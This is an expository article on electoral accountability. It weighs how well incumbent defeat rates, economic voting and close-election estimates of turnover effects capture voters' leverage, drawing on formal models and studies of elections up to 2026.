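# Incumbent turnover and economic voting as measures of electoral accountability

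## Electoral accountability and what a measure of it should show

Electoral accountability means that voters can keep or remove an incumbent (the person, party or coalition in office when an election is held) based on its record. Political scientists commonly judge how well it works by how often incumbents lose, how closely votes follow the economy, and whether voters punish a poor record more heavily where it is clear who governs. Whether any of these indicators captures accountability depends on what elections can do for voters.

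Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first printed in 1999, defines A as accountable to B when A is understood to have a duty to act on B's behalf and B can sanction or reward A for how A does it. Employees are accountable to their employers in this sense, and politicians to their electorates. Voters' power is cruder than an employer's because they can only renew a government's term or end it, not dock its pay or hold it to a contract. That decision might serve voters through sanctioning, where the prospect of removal makes politicians work harder in office, or through selection, where voters use politicians' records to identify and keep those who are able or honest.

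### The threat of removal

The economist Robert Barro gave an early formal account of sanctioning. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, imagined an officeholder who profits privately from public spending, for instance because contractors hand back part of what the state overpays them, and who therefore wants to spend more than the public does. Voters respond with a ceiling on spending. An officeholder who stays under it keeps the job, and one who breaks it loses. Let M be the most the officeholder could take in a term, m the amount the ceiling allows, s the official salary and w the pay available outside politics. Staying under the ceiling pays when

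M − m < e^(−rτ) × (M + s − w),

where τ is the length of a term and r the rate at which the officeholder discounts the future. The left side is the private gain forgone now, and the right side is the present value of what another term would add. Voters can lower the ceiling until the two sides almost meet. Any lower, and the officeholder would take everything and leave. Longer terms weaken the voters' hand because the next term's rewards lie further off, and in a known final term the threat has no force at all.

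A count of defeats in Barro's model would be zero. The officeholder complies only for fear of losing, and wins every election until retirement.

In Barro's model, voters can see exactly what the officeholder does. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn 1986) drops that assumption. Its voters see only a result, which depends on both the government's effort and luck, while the government knows its luck before it decides how hard to work. For example, suppose the result is effort multiplied by luck, luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and keeping office is worth 8 units of effort to the government. Voters will keep any government that delivers a result of at least 4. If luck is 0.8, the government needs 5 units of effort to meet that standard, so it makes the effort and stays in office. If luck is 0.4, it would need 10 units, which is more than office is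 worth, so it does nothing and loses. The government breaks even when luck is 0.5, so it loses office half the time and voters get an average result of 2.

| Value of keeping office | Voters' standard | Chance of defeat | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 |

When office is worth 8, the best standard these voters can set is 4. The government makes little effort if they ask for too little and gives up if they ask for too much. Defeat rates of 25% and 75% give voters the same average result. Halving the value of office halves both the best standard and the average result, but governments lose just as often. Ferejohn shows more generally that, under a common condition on how luck varies, the value of office affects how much voters can demand but not the chance of defeat. He adds that voters have less control in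 a two-party system, because a defeated party can expect to return to office before long and so has less to fear from losing.

Gieczewski and Li (2023) correct a mistake in Ferejohn's solution in a comment that shares his paper's title, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Ferejohn had voters choose each election's standard as though it affected only that term. But a tough standard in the future makes office less valuable today, which reduces effort today. Voters therefore do better to start strict and grow more lenient. When luck is evenly spread, each unit of effort is equally burdensome, and losers never return to office, the chance of defeat starts at one half and falls from election to election towards about 0.32, the solution of 1 − 2x + x ln x = 0. The value of office does not appear in that equation either. The correction therefore changes the defeat rate that goes with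 the best available control, but the rate is still a poor guide to how much control voters have.

Defeats can also be rare because voters have no control over the government. Ferejohn shows this with an electorate in which each voter looks only at his or her own share of what the government provides. The government needs only a majority, so it can satisfy the voters who demand least, and those left out do better to lower their own demands. Eventually no voter demands anything, and the government is reelected without making any effort. Like Barro's disciplined officeholder, it would never lose an election. Voters can avoid this outcome if they agree to judge the government by a total, such as the performance of the national economy, instead of by their own shares.

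### Choosing the better politician

All the politicians in Ferejohn's model are alike, so a voter who throws out a government gets an identical one. The threat to do so is believable because the voter loses nothing by carrying it out, but the same assumption makes it fragile. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) describe an objection that readers often draw from Fearon's chapter: once politicians differ, voters who look ahead will pick whoever seems likely to deliver more, and will not dismiss a capable incumbent merely to make good on a threat. They reply that whether punishing and selecting conflict depends on how politicians differ. If some are tempted to shirk and others are not, a poor result is evidence that the incumbent is the type who shirks, so removing the incumbent serves both purposes.

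Opinion has moved some way towards selection. Citing a 2012 review of the field by Scott Ashworth, Maloy (2014) reports in *Linkages of Electoral Accountability* that some scholars now think good conduct in office may reflect the kind of person who holds it more than pressure from voters. Election returns alone will rarely show which explanation is right, because a voter who wants to punish a bad record and a voter who wants to choose a good candidate can vote the same way.

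The two jobs of elections, motivating effort and selecting able politicians, can also conflict. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) models a politician who serves one term and then faces a challenger. The winner serves a last term with no electoral reason to make an effort. Results depend on effort, ability and chance, and voters observe only the result. In one worked example, six politicians in ten are able. With moderate effort, an able politician produces 37 on average and a weak one 35; with high effort, the figures are 39 and 38. Raising the value of office from 5 to 10 moves incumbents from moderate to high effort, which lifts the average first-term result from 36.2 to 38.6. It also shrinks the gap between able and weak politicians from two points to one, so voters find it harder to tell them apart. The chance of having an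 able politician in the last term drops from about 76% to 69%. Without effort, an able politician still produces 36 in that term and a weak one nothing, so over both terms voters end up slightly worse off, with about 63.5 instead of 63.7.

The loss is tiny, and the example shows only that such a loss can occur. It occurs only if effort narrows the gap between good and bad politicians. This might happen when the task is overseeing the civil service and a weak leader gains most from extra vigilance. When ability multiplies the effect of effort, as in designing an ambitious reform that only a respected leader can get officials to carry out, stronger incentives help voters learn.

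The same paper also shows that voters can set a lower bar for re-election when they expect more effort, which is a more serious problem for measuring accountability. Ashworth and colleagues construct a case in which the incumbent has a 10% chance of being able and the challenger an 80% chance. When expected effort doubles, the result needed for re-election drops from about 5.1 to about 4.8. More effort makes results more revealing in this case, so a surprisingly good one counts for more in the incumbent's favor. Ashworth and colleagues therefore warn against inferring the strength of accountability from how voters behave, as much empirical work does. They also show that two societies with identical institutions can settle at different levels of effort simply because voters and politicians expect different things of each other.

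Recent theory suggests that either incentives or selection can be enough to produce good outcomes in the long run. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who can keep replacing officeholders, some of whom always make an effort while others are opportunists. Good long-run outcomes are always attainable in the model. When conditions favor incentives, opportunists may keep working, though they may also end up shirking to some degree permanently. Otherwise, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and good outcomes depend on selection. A long spell without defeats could then mean that voters have found an officeholder worth keeping.

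### From a result to a removal and back

Sanctioning and selection both rely on retrospective voting, which means voting on a government's past record instead of on promises. According to Stephanopoulos in *Discounting Accountability*, this requires voters to know about the record, form a judgment of it, attribute responsibility for it and vote accordingly. The American evidence he reviews is discouraging on all four points. Most people cannot name one bill that their representative in Congress has supported or opposed in the past few years, and partisans tend to credit their own side for good times and blame the other side for bad ones. Some retrospective voting does occur in presidential elections, but it is based on broad matters like the state of the economy.

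Those conditions cover the voters' part, but accountability needs a longer chain: the government affects a result, voters see it, attribute it to the government and vote on it, their votes remove the government, and its removal changes later results. Voters have leverage, the power to change what happens to them by removing or threatening to remove a government, only when the whole chain works. A country can therefore have free elections and frequent changes of government while its voters have very little leverage.

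If voters gain by selection, results should improve after a bad government loses office. If they gain by sanctioning, results should improve earlier, while governments are trying to avoid defeat, and the successor may perform no better than the government it replaced. Ferejohn's model is the extreme case, because its politicians are identical and voters can gain only from the threat of removal. Fear of removal therefore matters as much as removal itself, and a study that finds no change after a defeat does not show that the threat had no effect.

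The usual measures each cover a stretch of this chain.

| Link | Measure that covers it |
|---|---|
| The government affects the result | None of the three |
| Voters see the result | The economic vote, together with the two links below |
| Voters attribute it to the government | Findings on clarity of responsibility |
| Voters vote on it | The economic vote |
| Votes remove the government | Defeat rates |
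| Removal, or fear of it, changes later results | None of the three |

The economic vote is the change in support for the incumbent associated with a given change in economic conditions, or in how voters see them. It links economic results to votes but does not show how voters get from one to the other. Clarity of responsibility, meaning how easily voters can tell which party or office made policy, gives indirect evidence of attribution. If voters punish incumbents more where responsibility is clearer, they are presumably trying to work out who is to blame. Defeat rates capture only the last step, whether incumbents lose once the votes are counted.

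Maloy makes a similar point with a shorter chain, from elections to sanctions to responsive government. Sanctions and responsiveness can each exist without the other, since voters may dismiss politicians and see no change in policy, and politicians may serve voters well even when their careers don't depend on it. In Maloy's account, research on economic voting usually uses economic growth as a proxy for both voters' contentment and the government's performance, and doesn't account for the possibility that growth had little to do with the government's conduct.

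The earlier example, in which office is worth 8 to the government, shows how much that omission matters when outside forces settle more of the result and the government's effort counts for half as much as before. Voters who understand the change will halve their standard from 4 to 2. The government still loses half the time, and its survival still depends entirely on the result, but voters now receive 1 on average instead of 2. Voters who do not notice the change keep the standard of 4 and do worse. Even with perfect luck, the government would need all 8 units of effort to meet that standard, so it makes no effort, delivers nothing and loses every election. The defeat rate has doubled, which makes accountability look stronger by that measure even though voters now receive nothing.

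The last link in the chain can also fail unnoticed, if any successor would face the same constraints and fear of defeat could not make a government deliver more. If economic results came to depend more on AI systems and global firms than on governments, voters would lose leverage. Would defeat rates, the economic vote and the clarity findings fall too, or would they stay where they are?

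## How often incumbents lose

Researchers and journalists define an incumbent's defeat in several ways, so the same election can be a defeat under one definition and a victory under another. The loosest definition counts any fall in the governing party's vote share as a defeat, even if the party still wins comfortably. Some loss of vote share is also normal, because a party is usually the incumbent only if it did well at the previous election.

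### What counts as losing

In *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025) apply two stricter tests. An electoral turnover occurs when the incumbent candidate or party fails to come first, measured by votes in presidential elections and seats in parliamentary ones. An executive turnover occurs when an election leads to a leader from a different party taking over the government, so a prime minister who makes way for a party colleague does not count.

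In presidential elections the two tests usually give the same result, but in parliamentary systems a beaten party can sometimes keep power by forming a new coalition. In parliamentary elections that decide who leads the government, narrowly losing first place raises the chance of an executive turnover by only 38 percentage points.

Different tests of whether an incumbent lost can give different results for the same election, as in Spain in 2023. The governing Socialists raised their vote share by 3.7 percentage points, failed to win the most seats, and then formed another coalition government (Revolving Door Project, *Inflation Did Not Make A Democratic Loss Inevitable*, 2024). This was an electoral turnover, because the conservative People's Party overtook them in seats, but not an executive turnover, because the same prime minister stayed in office.

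The next Spanish election, on November 29, 2026, may instead produce an executive turnover without an electoral one. *New breed of "anti politics" is punishing left and right* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the People's Party took 132 seats and the far-right Vox 52, and that most experts expect them to govern together. That would be an executive turnover, because the opposition would take over the government. But Marx and colleagues treat the party that won the most seats in the previous election as the parliamentary incumbent, and in 2023 that was the People's Party. If it came first again, they would record no electoral turnover.

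The re-election rate for legislators is the share of sitting members who win another term. It can stay high even when the government changes, because a few marginal seats may decide which party has a majority.

The incumbency advantage is how much holding office now raises the chance of holding it after the next election. Nobody can count it directly, because it depends on what would have happened if the incumbent had lost the previous election. If 60% of a region's voters always back the same party, that party never loses, but its incumbency advantage is zero because being in office doesn't improve its chances.

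Over the long run, incumbents have usually come first. Marx and colleagues identified an incumbent in 2,488 national elections between 1946 and 2018, across 201 countries and territories. In an earlier version of their paper, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2022) report that turnovers became much more frequent from the early 1990s and averaged 40% in recent years. About four in ten of the elections in the published sample took place outside democracies, so the average includes many contests that the incumbent was unlikely to lose. The increase may be due as much to competitive elections spreading to new countries as to voters in old democracies becoming harsher on incumbents.

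### The elections of 2024 and after

Incumbents did unusually badly in 2024. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* found that the governing party lost vote share in all ten major countries that held national elections that year and appear in ParlGov, a database that mainly covers Europe. This had never happened in almost 120 years of records (Browne 2024, *The year of governing precariously*). By the end of December, the newspaper had extended the finding to 12 developed Western countries (Goddard 2024, *What the ‘Year of Democracy’ Taught Us*). CNN's Christian Edwards made the broader claim that every governing party facing election in a developed country that year lost vote share.

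Browne lists losses of almost 20 percentage points for Britain's Conservatives, 13.4 for Portugal's Socialists, 7.9 for Japan's Liberal Democrats, 2.9 for the US Democrats and 1.9 for Ireland's governing coalition. The size of the loss was a poor predictor of who lost power. The Democrats' small loss was enough to lose them the presidency, while Japan's Liberal Democrats lost nearly three times as much support and stayed in office without a majority.

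Other counts covered more countries or a longer period. *Democrats aren't alone* (Burton, 2024), an analysis for the polling site 538, found that the incumbent party lost seats or vote share in over 80% of the democracies that voted in 2024. It counted countries as democracies if they scored at least 5 on the 2023 Democracy Index, and left out elections that the opposition boycotted. The Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky instead counted removals from office, and found that incumbents had been ousted in 40 of 54 elections in Western democracies since 2020 (Rising, Lawless and Riccardi, 2024, *Since the pandemic, incumbents have been ousted in 40 of 54 elections*).

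| Count | What counts as losing | Elections covered | Share that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | Lower vote share | Ten, later 12, developed countries in 2024 | All |
| 538 | Fewer seats or lower vote share | Democracies that voted in 2024 | Over 80% |
| Levitsky | Removal from office | 54 elections in Western democracies, 2020–2024 | 74% |
| Marx and colleagues | Failure to come first | National elections worldwide, in the years before 2022 | About 40% |

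The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group disputing claims that inflation had doomed the Democrats, objects that such results depend on which countries and years analysts include. Mexico's governing party won the presidency in June 2024 with 59.4% of the vote, up from 53.2% six years earlier. The Dominican Republic's governing party also gained. In 2023, when the price rises were more recent, incumbents did well in Greece and Estonia but lost in the Netherlands, Finland and Slovakia.

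Even within one country, whether the governing party gained or lost votes can depend on which contest is measured. In 2024, Taiwan's governing party gained about two points in the legislative vote and lost 17.1 points in the presidential vote, but still won the presidency.

The objection refutes the idea that voters everywhere threw out whoever was in power, but it does less to weaken the finding about vote share. Burton's wider list of democracies included both Mexico and the Dominican Republic, and more than 80% of incumbents still lost vote share.

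The run of falling vote shares ended in 2025. Governing parties in Australia, Canada, Norway, Portugal and Singapore all raised their share of the vote and stayed in office. In December 2024, Browne had been pessimistic about two of them, pointing out that Canada's Liberals had half the Conservatives' support and seeing little to encourage Labor in Australia.

Pew Research Center's *Global Elections in 2024* ends by listing six countries due to vote in 2025. The list is a useful test because Pew made it before anyone knew the results. Governing parties stayed in power in Canada, Jamaica, Norway and Singapore, and lost it in Chile and Germany. The results are just as mixed when other prominent elections are included.

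| Year | Governing party kept the executive | Governing party lost the executive |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Australia, Canada, Jamaica, Norway, Portugal, Singapore | Bolivia, Chile, Czech Republic, Germany, South Korea |
| 2026 | Brazil, Japan | Hungary, Spain |

Some of these entries need qualification. Germany's Social Democrats lost the chancellorship but stayed in government as a junior partner. Spain's entry assumes that the expected coalition takes office. Brazil's entry relies on a pseudonymous newsletter, Beefeater Fella's *HAS THE RIGHT WING POPULIST BUBBLE HAS BURST?* (2026), which reports that the right lost the presidential race. Poland's 2025 presidential election fits neither column, because the winner came from the outgoing president's camp but beat the governing coalition's candidate. The president's party did badly in the 2026 US midterms, but the president stayed in office.

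Governing parties lost the executive in seven of these 15 elections. That share is closer to the long-run turnover share than to Levitsky's 74%, though a different choice of countries could easily change it. *The Curse of the Incumbent* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes David Graham of *The Atlantic*, who was still calling the anti-incumbent wave "an important shift" in October 2026. The mixed results since 2024 only partly support that view.

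### The close-election comparison

None of these counts shows whether being in office helps or hurts. Levitsky interpreted the 40 defeats he counted as "a huge incumbent disadvantage", but the losing parties might have done just as badly in opposition. Incumbents also differ from challengers in popularity, money and much else, so a gap between their success rates may not result from holding office.

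The close-election comparison gets round this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares narrow winners with narrow losers as if chance had decided between them. When very few votes separate two parties, something as arbitrary as the weather on polling day may settle who wins. Across many such contests, the winners and losers should be alike on average, except that the winners took office.

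Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, apply the method to national elections. They begin by taking the winner and the runner-up of each election and recording the margin between them, X, as a positive number for the winner and a negative number for the runner-up. They then record a later outcome, Y, which might be 1 if the party wins the next election and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, they fit a line on each side of zero, using only elections that were reasonably close:

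Y = α + βT + γX + δTX + ε.

Here T is 1 for winners and 0 for runners-up, and ε covers everything else that affects the outcome. The terms in X account for the fact that parties with bigger margins may also do better later, with separate slopes for winners and runners-up. These terms are zero when the margin is zero, so the predicted outcome is α for a party that only just lost and α + β for one that only just won. The difference, β, is the incumbency advantage.

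Mayors rarely control when elections are held, so winning the next election is a natural outcome to study for them, but national leaders often do control the timing. In the data that Descamps and colleagues use, 39% of elections either took place more than six months from the scheduled end of the term or never took place. Their main outcome is therefore whether a party is in power six months after the term should have ended, regardless of how it came to power. For example, Barack Obama won a four-year term on November 4, 2008, so they check who was US president on May 3, 2013. It was still Obama, so the Democrats score 1 for the 2008 election and the Republicans score 0.

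The comparison is not valid if incumbents can rig close races, because narrow winners would then differ from narrow losers before taking office. Descamps and colleagues test for this by checking whether narrow winners were more likely than narrow losers to be in power six months before the election. They find no significant difference overall, but in autocracies, and in elections that experts rated as not free and fair, narrow winners were more likely to have been in power already. Estimates for those elections may therefore reflect the power incumbents already held as well as the effect of the latest win.

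### Where holding office helps

Descamps and colleagues first gathered 94 estimates, from 58 studies in 29 countries, of how narrowly winning an election affects a party's chance of winning the next one. The estimates covered local and regional offices and individual seats in national parliaments. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, a narrow win raised the chance by 14 percentage points on average. Elsewhere it lowered the chance by 5 points. A narrow win raised the chance by 26 points in Western Europe and North America, and lowered it by 6 points in both Africa and Latin America.

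Local incumbents also do better in countries with less corruption. A party's incumbency advantage has a correlation of −0.74 with corruption and 0.60 with income per person. Both figures come from only 18 countries, and richer countries tend to be less corrupt, so it is hard to tell from them which of the two matters. Descamps and colleagues cite work by Miriam Golden and Eugenia Nazrullaeva that found legislators' re-election rates are also higher in richer countries.

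For national office, the data cover presidential and parliamentary elections from 1945 to 2023. On average, narrowly winning raises a party's chance of being in power six months after the scheduled end of its term by 10 percentage points, from about 37% to 47%. The estimate is fairly uncertain (p = 0.065), and the advantage disappears within three years. The effect also varies widely between places, as these estimates in percentage points show.

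| Elections | Effect on being in power after the term | Effect on winning the next election |
|---|---|---|
| All | +10 | +1 (not significant) |
| Western Europe and North America | +26 | +21 |
| Latin America | −10 (not significant) | −11 (not significant) |
| Asia and Oceania | −17 | −23 |
| Autocracies | +20 | −14 |

In Western Europe and North America, incumbents stay in power mainly by winning again. But the estimates imply that even there, narrow winners win the next election only about 57% of the time, compared with 36% for narrow losers. A government can therefore benefit from being in office and still have a substantial chance of defeat, which is another reason not to infer an incumbent disadvantage from a run of losses.

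Autocracies show the opposite pattern, with narrow winners less likely than narrow losers to win the next election but more likely to be in power after their term should have ended. This is because some elections never happen, or happen late or unfairly. In the least democratic fifth of countries, 17% of elections were not followed by another within six months of the date it was due, compared with 2% in the most democratic fifth. Early elections were about equally common in both groups, at 26% and 24%.

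Africa has the largest national incumbency advantage of any region, at 42 points, although its local incumbents are at a disadvantage. Narrow winners are almost three times as likely as narrow losers to be in power after the term. Descamps and colleagues divide the advantage in each group of countries into three parts: staying in power without another election, after an unfair one, and after a free and fair one. In Africa and in poorer countries, much of the advantage comes from elections that are unfair or never held, while in rich democracies nearly all of it comes from free and fair elections.

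The national advantage is therefore large in both the most and the least democratic countries. It is smallest in between, where voters regularly remove governments and leaders are too constrained to cancel the vote.

The trend over time also complicates using incumbents' survival as a measure of democracy. Descamps and colleagues find that the national incumbency advantage has generally fallen over recent decades, including between 2005 and 2023, even though the share of elections that were not free and fair rose. In autocracies, however, the advantage has been larger since 1990 than before.

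### When the same defeat rate means different things

Incumbents in a well-governed country may keep winning because voters like what they have done. Descamps and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the large incumbency advantage in established democracies, where the hope of re-election can encourage good performance. They also point out that incumbents get more publicity and raise money more easily, so a high re-election rate could reflect either voters' approval or these advantages.

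Incumbents can be just as secure where voters have little say. In Rwanda, Paul Kagame ran virtually unopposed in 2024 and won 99% of the vote, the US broadcaster VOA reported. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, kept office in January 2024 in an election that the opposition boycotted. Seven months later, mass protests drove her out, showing discontent that a count of election defeats would not have revealed.

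High defeat rates are also hard to interpret. Descamps and colleagues draw on *The Incumbency Curse*, a 2017 article by Marko Klašnja and Rocío Titiunik, to describe how voters can become caught in a corruption trap. Where corruption is widespread, voters assume that most politicians are dishonest, so they vote incumbents out. They may also have good reason to limit time in office, since politicians need time to build a network for siphoning off public money.

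Politicians who expect to lose have less reason to behave well. They take what they can while in office, and the prospect of a short, lucrative term attracts more dishonest candidates. Voters then see the corruption they expected and vote the next government out as well. These expectations are self-fulfilling, so elections regularly change who is in power without reducing corruption. The low success rates of local incumbents in corrupt countries fit this account, though the correlation alone cannot establish it.

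Rob Ford, a political scientist at the University of Manchester, raised a similar worry about the defeats of 2024. As Rising and colleagues report, Ford compared voters to a hanging judge: "The angels and the devils get chucked out alike". A small change to Barro's model, in which obeying the voters' spending ceiling guaranteed re-election and breaking it guaranteed defeat, shows why this would weaken accountability. Suppose instead that the chance of re-election is p for an officeholder who complies and q for one who does not. Complying now pays when

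M − m < (p − q) × e^(−rτ) × (M + s − w).

Only the factor (p − q) is new. It scales down the value of another term in office, so the officeholder's electoral incentive to behave well depends on the gap between p and q. If voters remove good and bad governments equally often, the gap is zero and there is no such incentive, whether the chance of re-election is 10% or 90%.

Four imaginary countries show how little the defeat rate reveals about that gap.

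| Country | Re-election after a good record | Re-election after a bad record | Governments with a good record | Defeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters keep good governments | 90% | 10% | All | 10% |
| Leaders manipulate elections | 90% | 90% | None | 10% |
| Voters remove bad governments | 90% | 10% | One in eight | 80% |
| Corruption trap | 20% | 20% | None | 80% |

Two of these countries have a defeat rate of 10%, but only one has voters who can punish a bad government. The same is true of the two countries with a rate of 80%. To tell the countries in each pair apart, an observer would need to know how governments had performed and whether that affected their chances of re-election.

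Even that would not explain why seven in eight governments still perform badly in the country where voters respond to the record exactly as they should, by removing bad governments.

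## What changes after an incumbent loses

Removing a bad government helps voters only if policy or results improve afterwards. In the hypothetical country where voters usually dismiss bad governments but seven governments in eight are bad, most defeats replace one bad government with another. The turnover effect is the difference that an incumbent's defeat makes to later policy and results. It measures leverage better than a defeat rate does because it includes what happens after removal. It still misses what voters gain when incumbents behave better for fear of removal, which is the only gain possible in Ferejohn's model.

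Measuring the effect of an incumbent's defeat requires comparing what followed with what would have happened if the incumbent had survived, which the close-election method estimates. A before-and-after comparison cannot measure this effect because governments often lose during a slump, and the economy might have recovered, or kept shrinking, whoever won.

### Narrow defeats and narrow survivals

The main evidence comes from the 2,488 postwar elections (671 presidential and 1,817 parliamentary) that Marx and colleagues also used to count turnovers. For each election, they calculate the strongest challenger's lead over the incumbent, measured in votes for presidential elections and in seats for parliamentary ones. The incumbent narrowly lost if this lead is just above zero and narrowly survived if it is just below.

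They then compare each outcome's average over the four years after the election with its value in the year before. If inflation was 8% before the election and averaged 5% afterwards, the improvement is three points. The turnover effect is the jump in improvement as the challenger's lead crosses zero. The estimate for overall performance uses about 860 elections in which the lead was within 14.4 points of zero.

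Marx and colleagues combine the outcomes into two indices. The economic index averages growth in GDP per person, inflation, unemployment and trade intensity (imports plus exports as a share of GDP). Lower inflation and unemployment count as improvements. The general index averages the economic index, the UN's Human Development Index (which covers income, life expectancy and education) and expert ratings of democracy. To put everything on one scale, they divide each change by its standard deviation, which measures how much that change varies across elections.

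An incumbent's narrow defeat raises the economic index by 0.27 standard deviations and the general index by 0.28, compared with a narrow win. Chance alone would rarely produce gains that large (p = 0.003 and p = 0.004). The effects on individual outcomes vary much more. The third column below converts each effect into ordinary units using the spread of that outcome in the same data, so its figures are approximate.

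| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Rough equivalent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower inflation | 0.43 | 4 percentage points | 0.01 |
| More trade | 0.25 | 3.4% of GDP | 0.03 |
| Lower unemployment | 0.22 | 0.5 percentage points | 0.10 |
| Faster growth | 0.04 | 0.2 percentage points a year | 0.84 |
| Human development | 0.20 | 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.17 |
| Democracy | 0.19 | 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.04 |

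A gain of 0.27 on the economic index means that the four indicators improve, on average, by about a quarter of their usual variation. On a single indicator with a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a country from the middle to about the 61st percentile. Voters might well notice such a gain, but it is small compared with the ordinary differences between terms. Because the gain is relative, a country can get worse after a change of government and still count as having gained, if it would have got even worse under the old one.

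The benefits are small at first and grow until about the third year, so voters who judge a new government after twelve months will see little of them.

Countries with very high inflation account for much of the spread in inflation, so a turnover is unlikely to lower inflation by four points in a country with stable prices. Where inflation was above the median before the election, a turnover lowered it by 0.92 standard deviations. Where it was below the median, a turnover made almost no difference. Unemployment followed the same pattern, falling by 0.71 standard deviations where it had been high and 0.04 where it had been low.

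The evidence that a change of government has an effect is weakest for growth, the indicator that research on economic voting uses most often. Voters may therefore be rewarding and punishing governments for the result that a change of government affects least. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle this, because it is compatible with a change of government raising or lowering growth by more than a percentage point a year.

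The headline numbers also depend on what the indices include. The economics site VoxEU published a summary of an earlier version of the research, which reported gains of 0.34 for economic performance and 0.22 for overall performance. That version's economic index left out trade, and its overall index included a measure of peace. Counting trade as part of performance is debatable, since more trade is a means to prosperity and some voters oppose it. The trade result is also weaker in two other data sources, which give 0.18 and 0.06 standard deviations instead of 0.25.

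Experts may also rate a country as more democratic just because its government lost an election. Dropping those ratings raises the overall result to 0.35.

### Where a defeat matters more

If elections give voters leverage through the government's own decisions, turnover should matter more where the government has more freedom to act. The estimates of Marx and colleagues are consistent with this. On the general index, the gain is 0.37 after presidential elections and 0.22 after parliamentary ones. It is 0.33 where courts and legislatures limit the executive weakly and 0.15 where they limit it strongly. The gain is also larger in countries that trade less, where trade agreements and mobile capital presumably constrain the government less.

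Central bank independence allows a more specific test, because an independent bank takes much of the control over inflation away from elected politicians. Turnover lowers inflation by 1.05 standard deviations where the central bank had little independence, and by 0.44 where it had more.

These results fit the view that voters gain less from removing a government that controls less, but they fall well short of proving it. Most of the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47 for presidential against parliamentary elections, and p = 0.34 for weak against strong limits). Countries with weak courts or dependent central banks also differ from others in many ways besides their governments' freedom to act. The firmer finding is that the estimated effect on the general index is positive in all of these groups, and both before and after 1990.

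### Why a new government might do better

Marx and colleagues find no evidence that turnover damages the bureaucracy at the national level. Their estimate of its effect on bureaucratic quality is slightly positive, at 0.12 standard deviations, but not statistically significant. There are good reasons to expect harm, since new leaders have less experience, and a change of government makes policy harder to predict and can disrupt the civil service. Studies of local government have also found that turnover leads to patronage and the replacement of officials, which make services worse.

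One explanation for the gains is that new governments change policy more. Marx and colleagues find that turnovers lead to larger changes in public spending, tax revenue and debt, by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, although the evidence is fairly weak (p < 0.10). These changes aren't consistently up or down. A new government may be more willing to spend in a slump and save in a boom, when its predecessor would have kept the same policies. The gains are concentrated in countries with high inflation or high unemployment, which supports this idea.

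Corruption also appears to fall. The improvement ranges from 0.16 standard deviations on a measure of public sector corruption to 0.44 on the World Bank's index of how well countries control corruption. It grows over the term, which suggests that experts are not just reacting to the news of a defeat. But these measures mostly reflect perceptions, and on an index of actual corruption incidents, the improvement is 0.12 and not statistically significant.

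Marx and colleagues favor the explanation that newcomers have stronger incentives. A new leader still has a reputation to build, while voters have already made up their minds about an incumbent, who has less to gain from another good year. This would be a form of sanctioning, even though the benefit arrives after the removal. Selection seems to matter less. Narrowly elected challengers are not significantly younger, more left-wing or more populist than narrowly re-elected incumbents, and they do no better at the following election, which Marx and colleagues use as a rough sign of quality. Term limits do not explain the gains, since turnovers also improve results in parliamentary systems, which almost never limit leaders' terms.

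The case for incentives nevertheless rests largely on ruling out other explanations, and it fits poorly with the finding that estimated gains were larger where the previous turnover was more recent, though this difference could be due to chance. If long years in office wear governments down (*l'usure du pouvoir*, or the erosion of power), removing a long-serving party should help most.

The comparison does not show whether newcomers perform well or narrow survivors perform badly. A leader who barely won may expect to lose next time and stop trying, much as politicians do in a corruption trap. Part of the measured gain would then reflect what voters lose when a weakened incumbent survives.

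### Unlucky incumbents

Close elections may also be unrepresentative. An incumbent who barely wins may be worse than most and may have attracted an unusually strong challenger. If so, the gains from narrow turnovers would be weak evidence about the effects of removing an ordinary government.

Oil prices allow a partial test because they can make a race close for reasons outside the incumbent's control. Expensive oil hurts importing countries, and cheap oil hurts exporting ones. Marx and colleagues take the average yearly change in the world price over the two years before each election and reverse its sign for exporters, so that a high figure always means bad luck. In elections where luck was worse than the median, challengers did about two percentage points better on average.

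If the gains came only from getting rid of bad governments, they should shrink or vanish among these unlucky incumbents. They do shrink somewhat, from 0.28 standard deviations of overall performance in the full sample to 0.13 to 0.19, depending on how bad the luck had to be for an election to be included. But after the global crises of 1973, 1979 and 2007–08, the gains were larger than in the full sample.

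The test makes it less likely that bad incumbents explain the whole effect. It can't rule this out completely, because two points is a modest shift and many of the incumbents who faced unfavorable oil prices must also have been in trouble because of their own performance.

A second check estimates the effect in less close elections by adjusting for measurable differences between the countries where challengers won and those where they lost. When challengers win by up to 10 points, the gain on the general index is between 0.16 and 0.18 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the adjustment captures every relevant difference, which is a stronger assumption than the close-election comparison needs. Both checks suggest that an ordinary turnover helps, but by less than the headline figure.

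The evidence largely excludes landslides and many autocracies. Only 16% of elections decided by five points or fewer took place outside democracies, compared with about 40% of elections overall.

The main results also cover only the four years after an election. They hold when Marx and colleagues extend the period to as many as 10 years, but by then voters have usually voted again, and the results also reflect what later governments did. A better average does not mean that everyone gains. Turnovers appear to reduce poverty but have no discernible effect on inequality.

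Data on more elections would help with some of these problems. In *National Elections Database*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025) extend their collection of results to 6,309 elections between 1789 and 2023. Outcome data are harder to extend. The Human Development Index, for example, starts only in 1990.

### From losing votes to losing power

All these figures are for electoral turnovers, which in parliamentary systems do not always coincide with a change of government. In Denmark in 2011, the governing Venstre party won the most seats (26.3%, against 24.6% for the Social Democrats), but the Social Democrats' leader, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, became prime minister.

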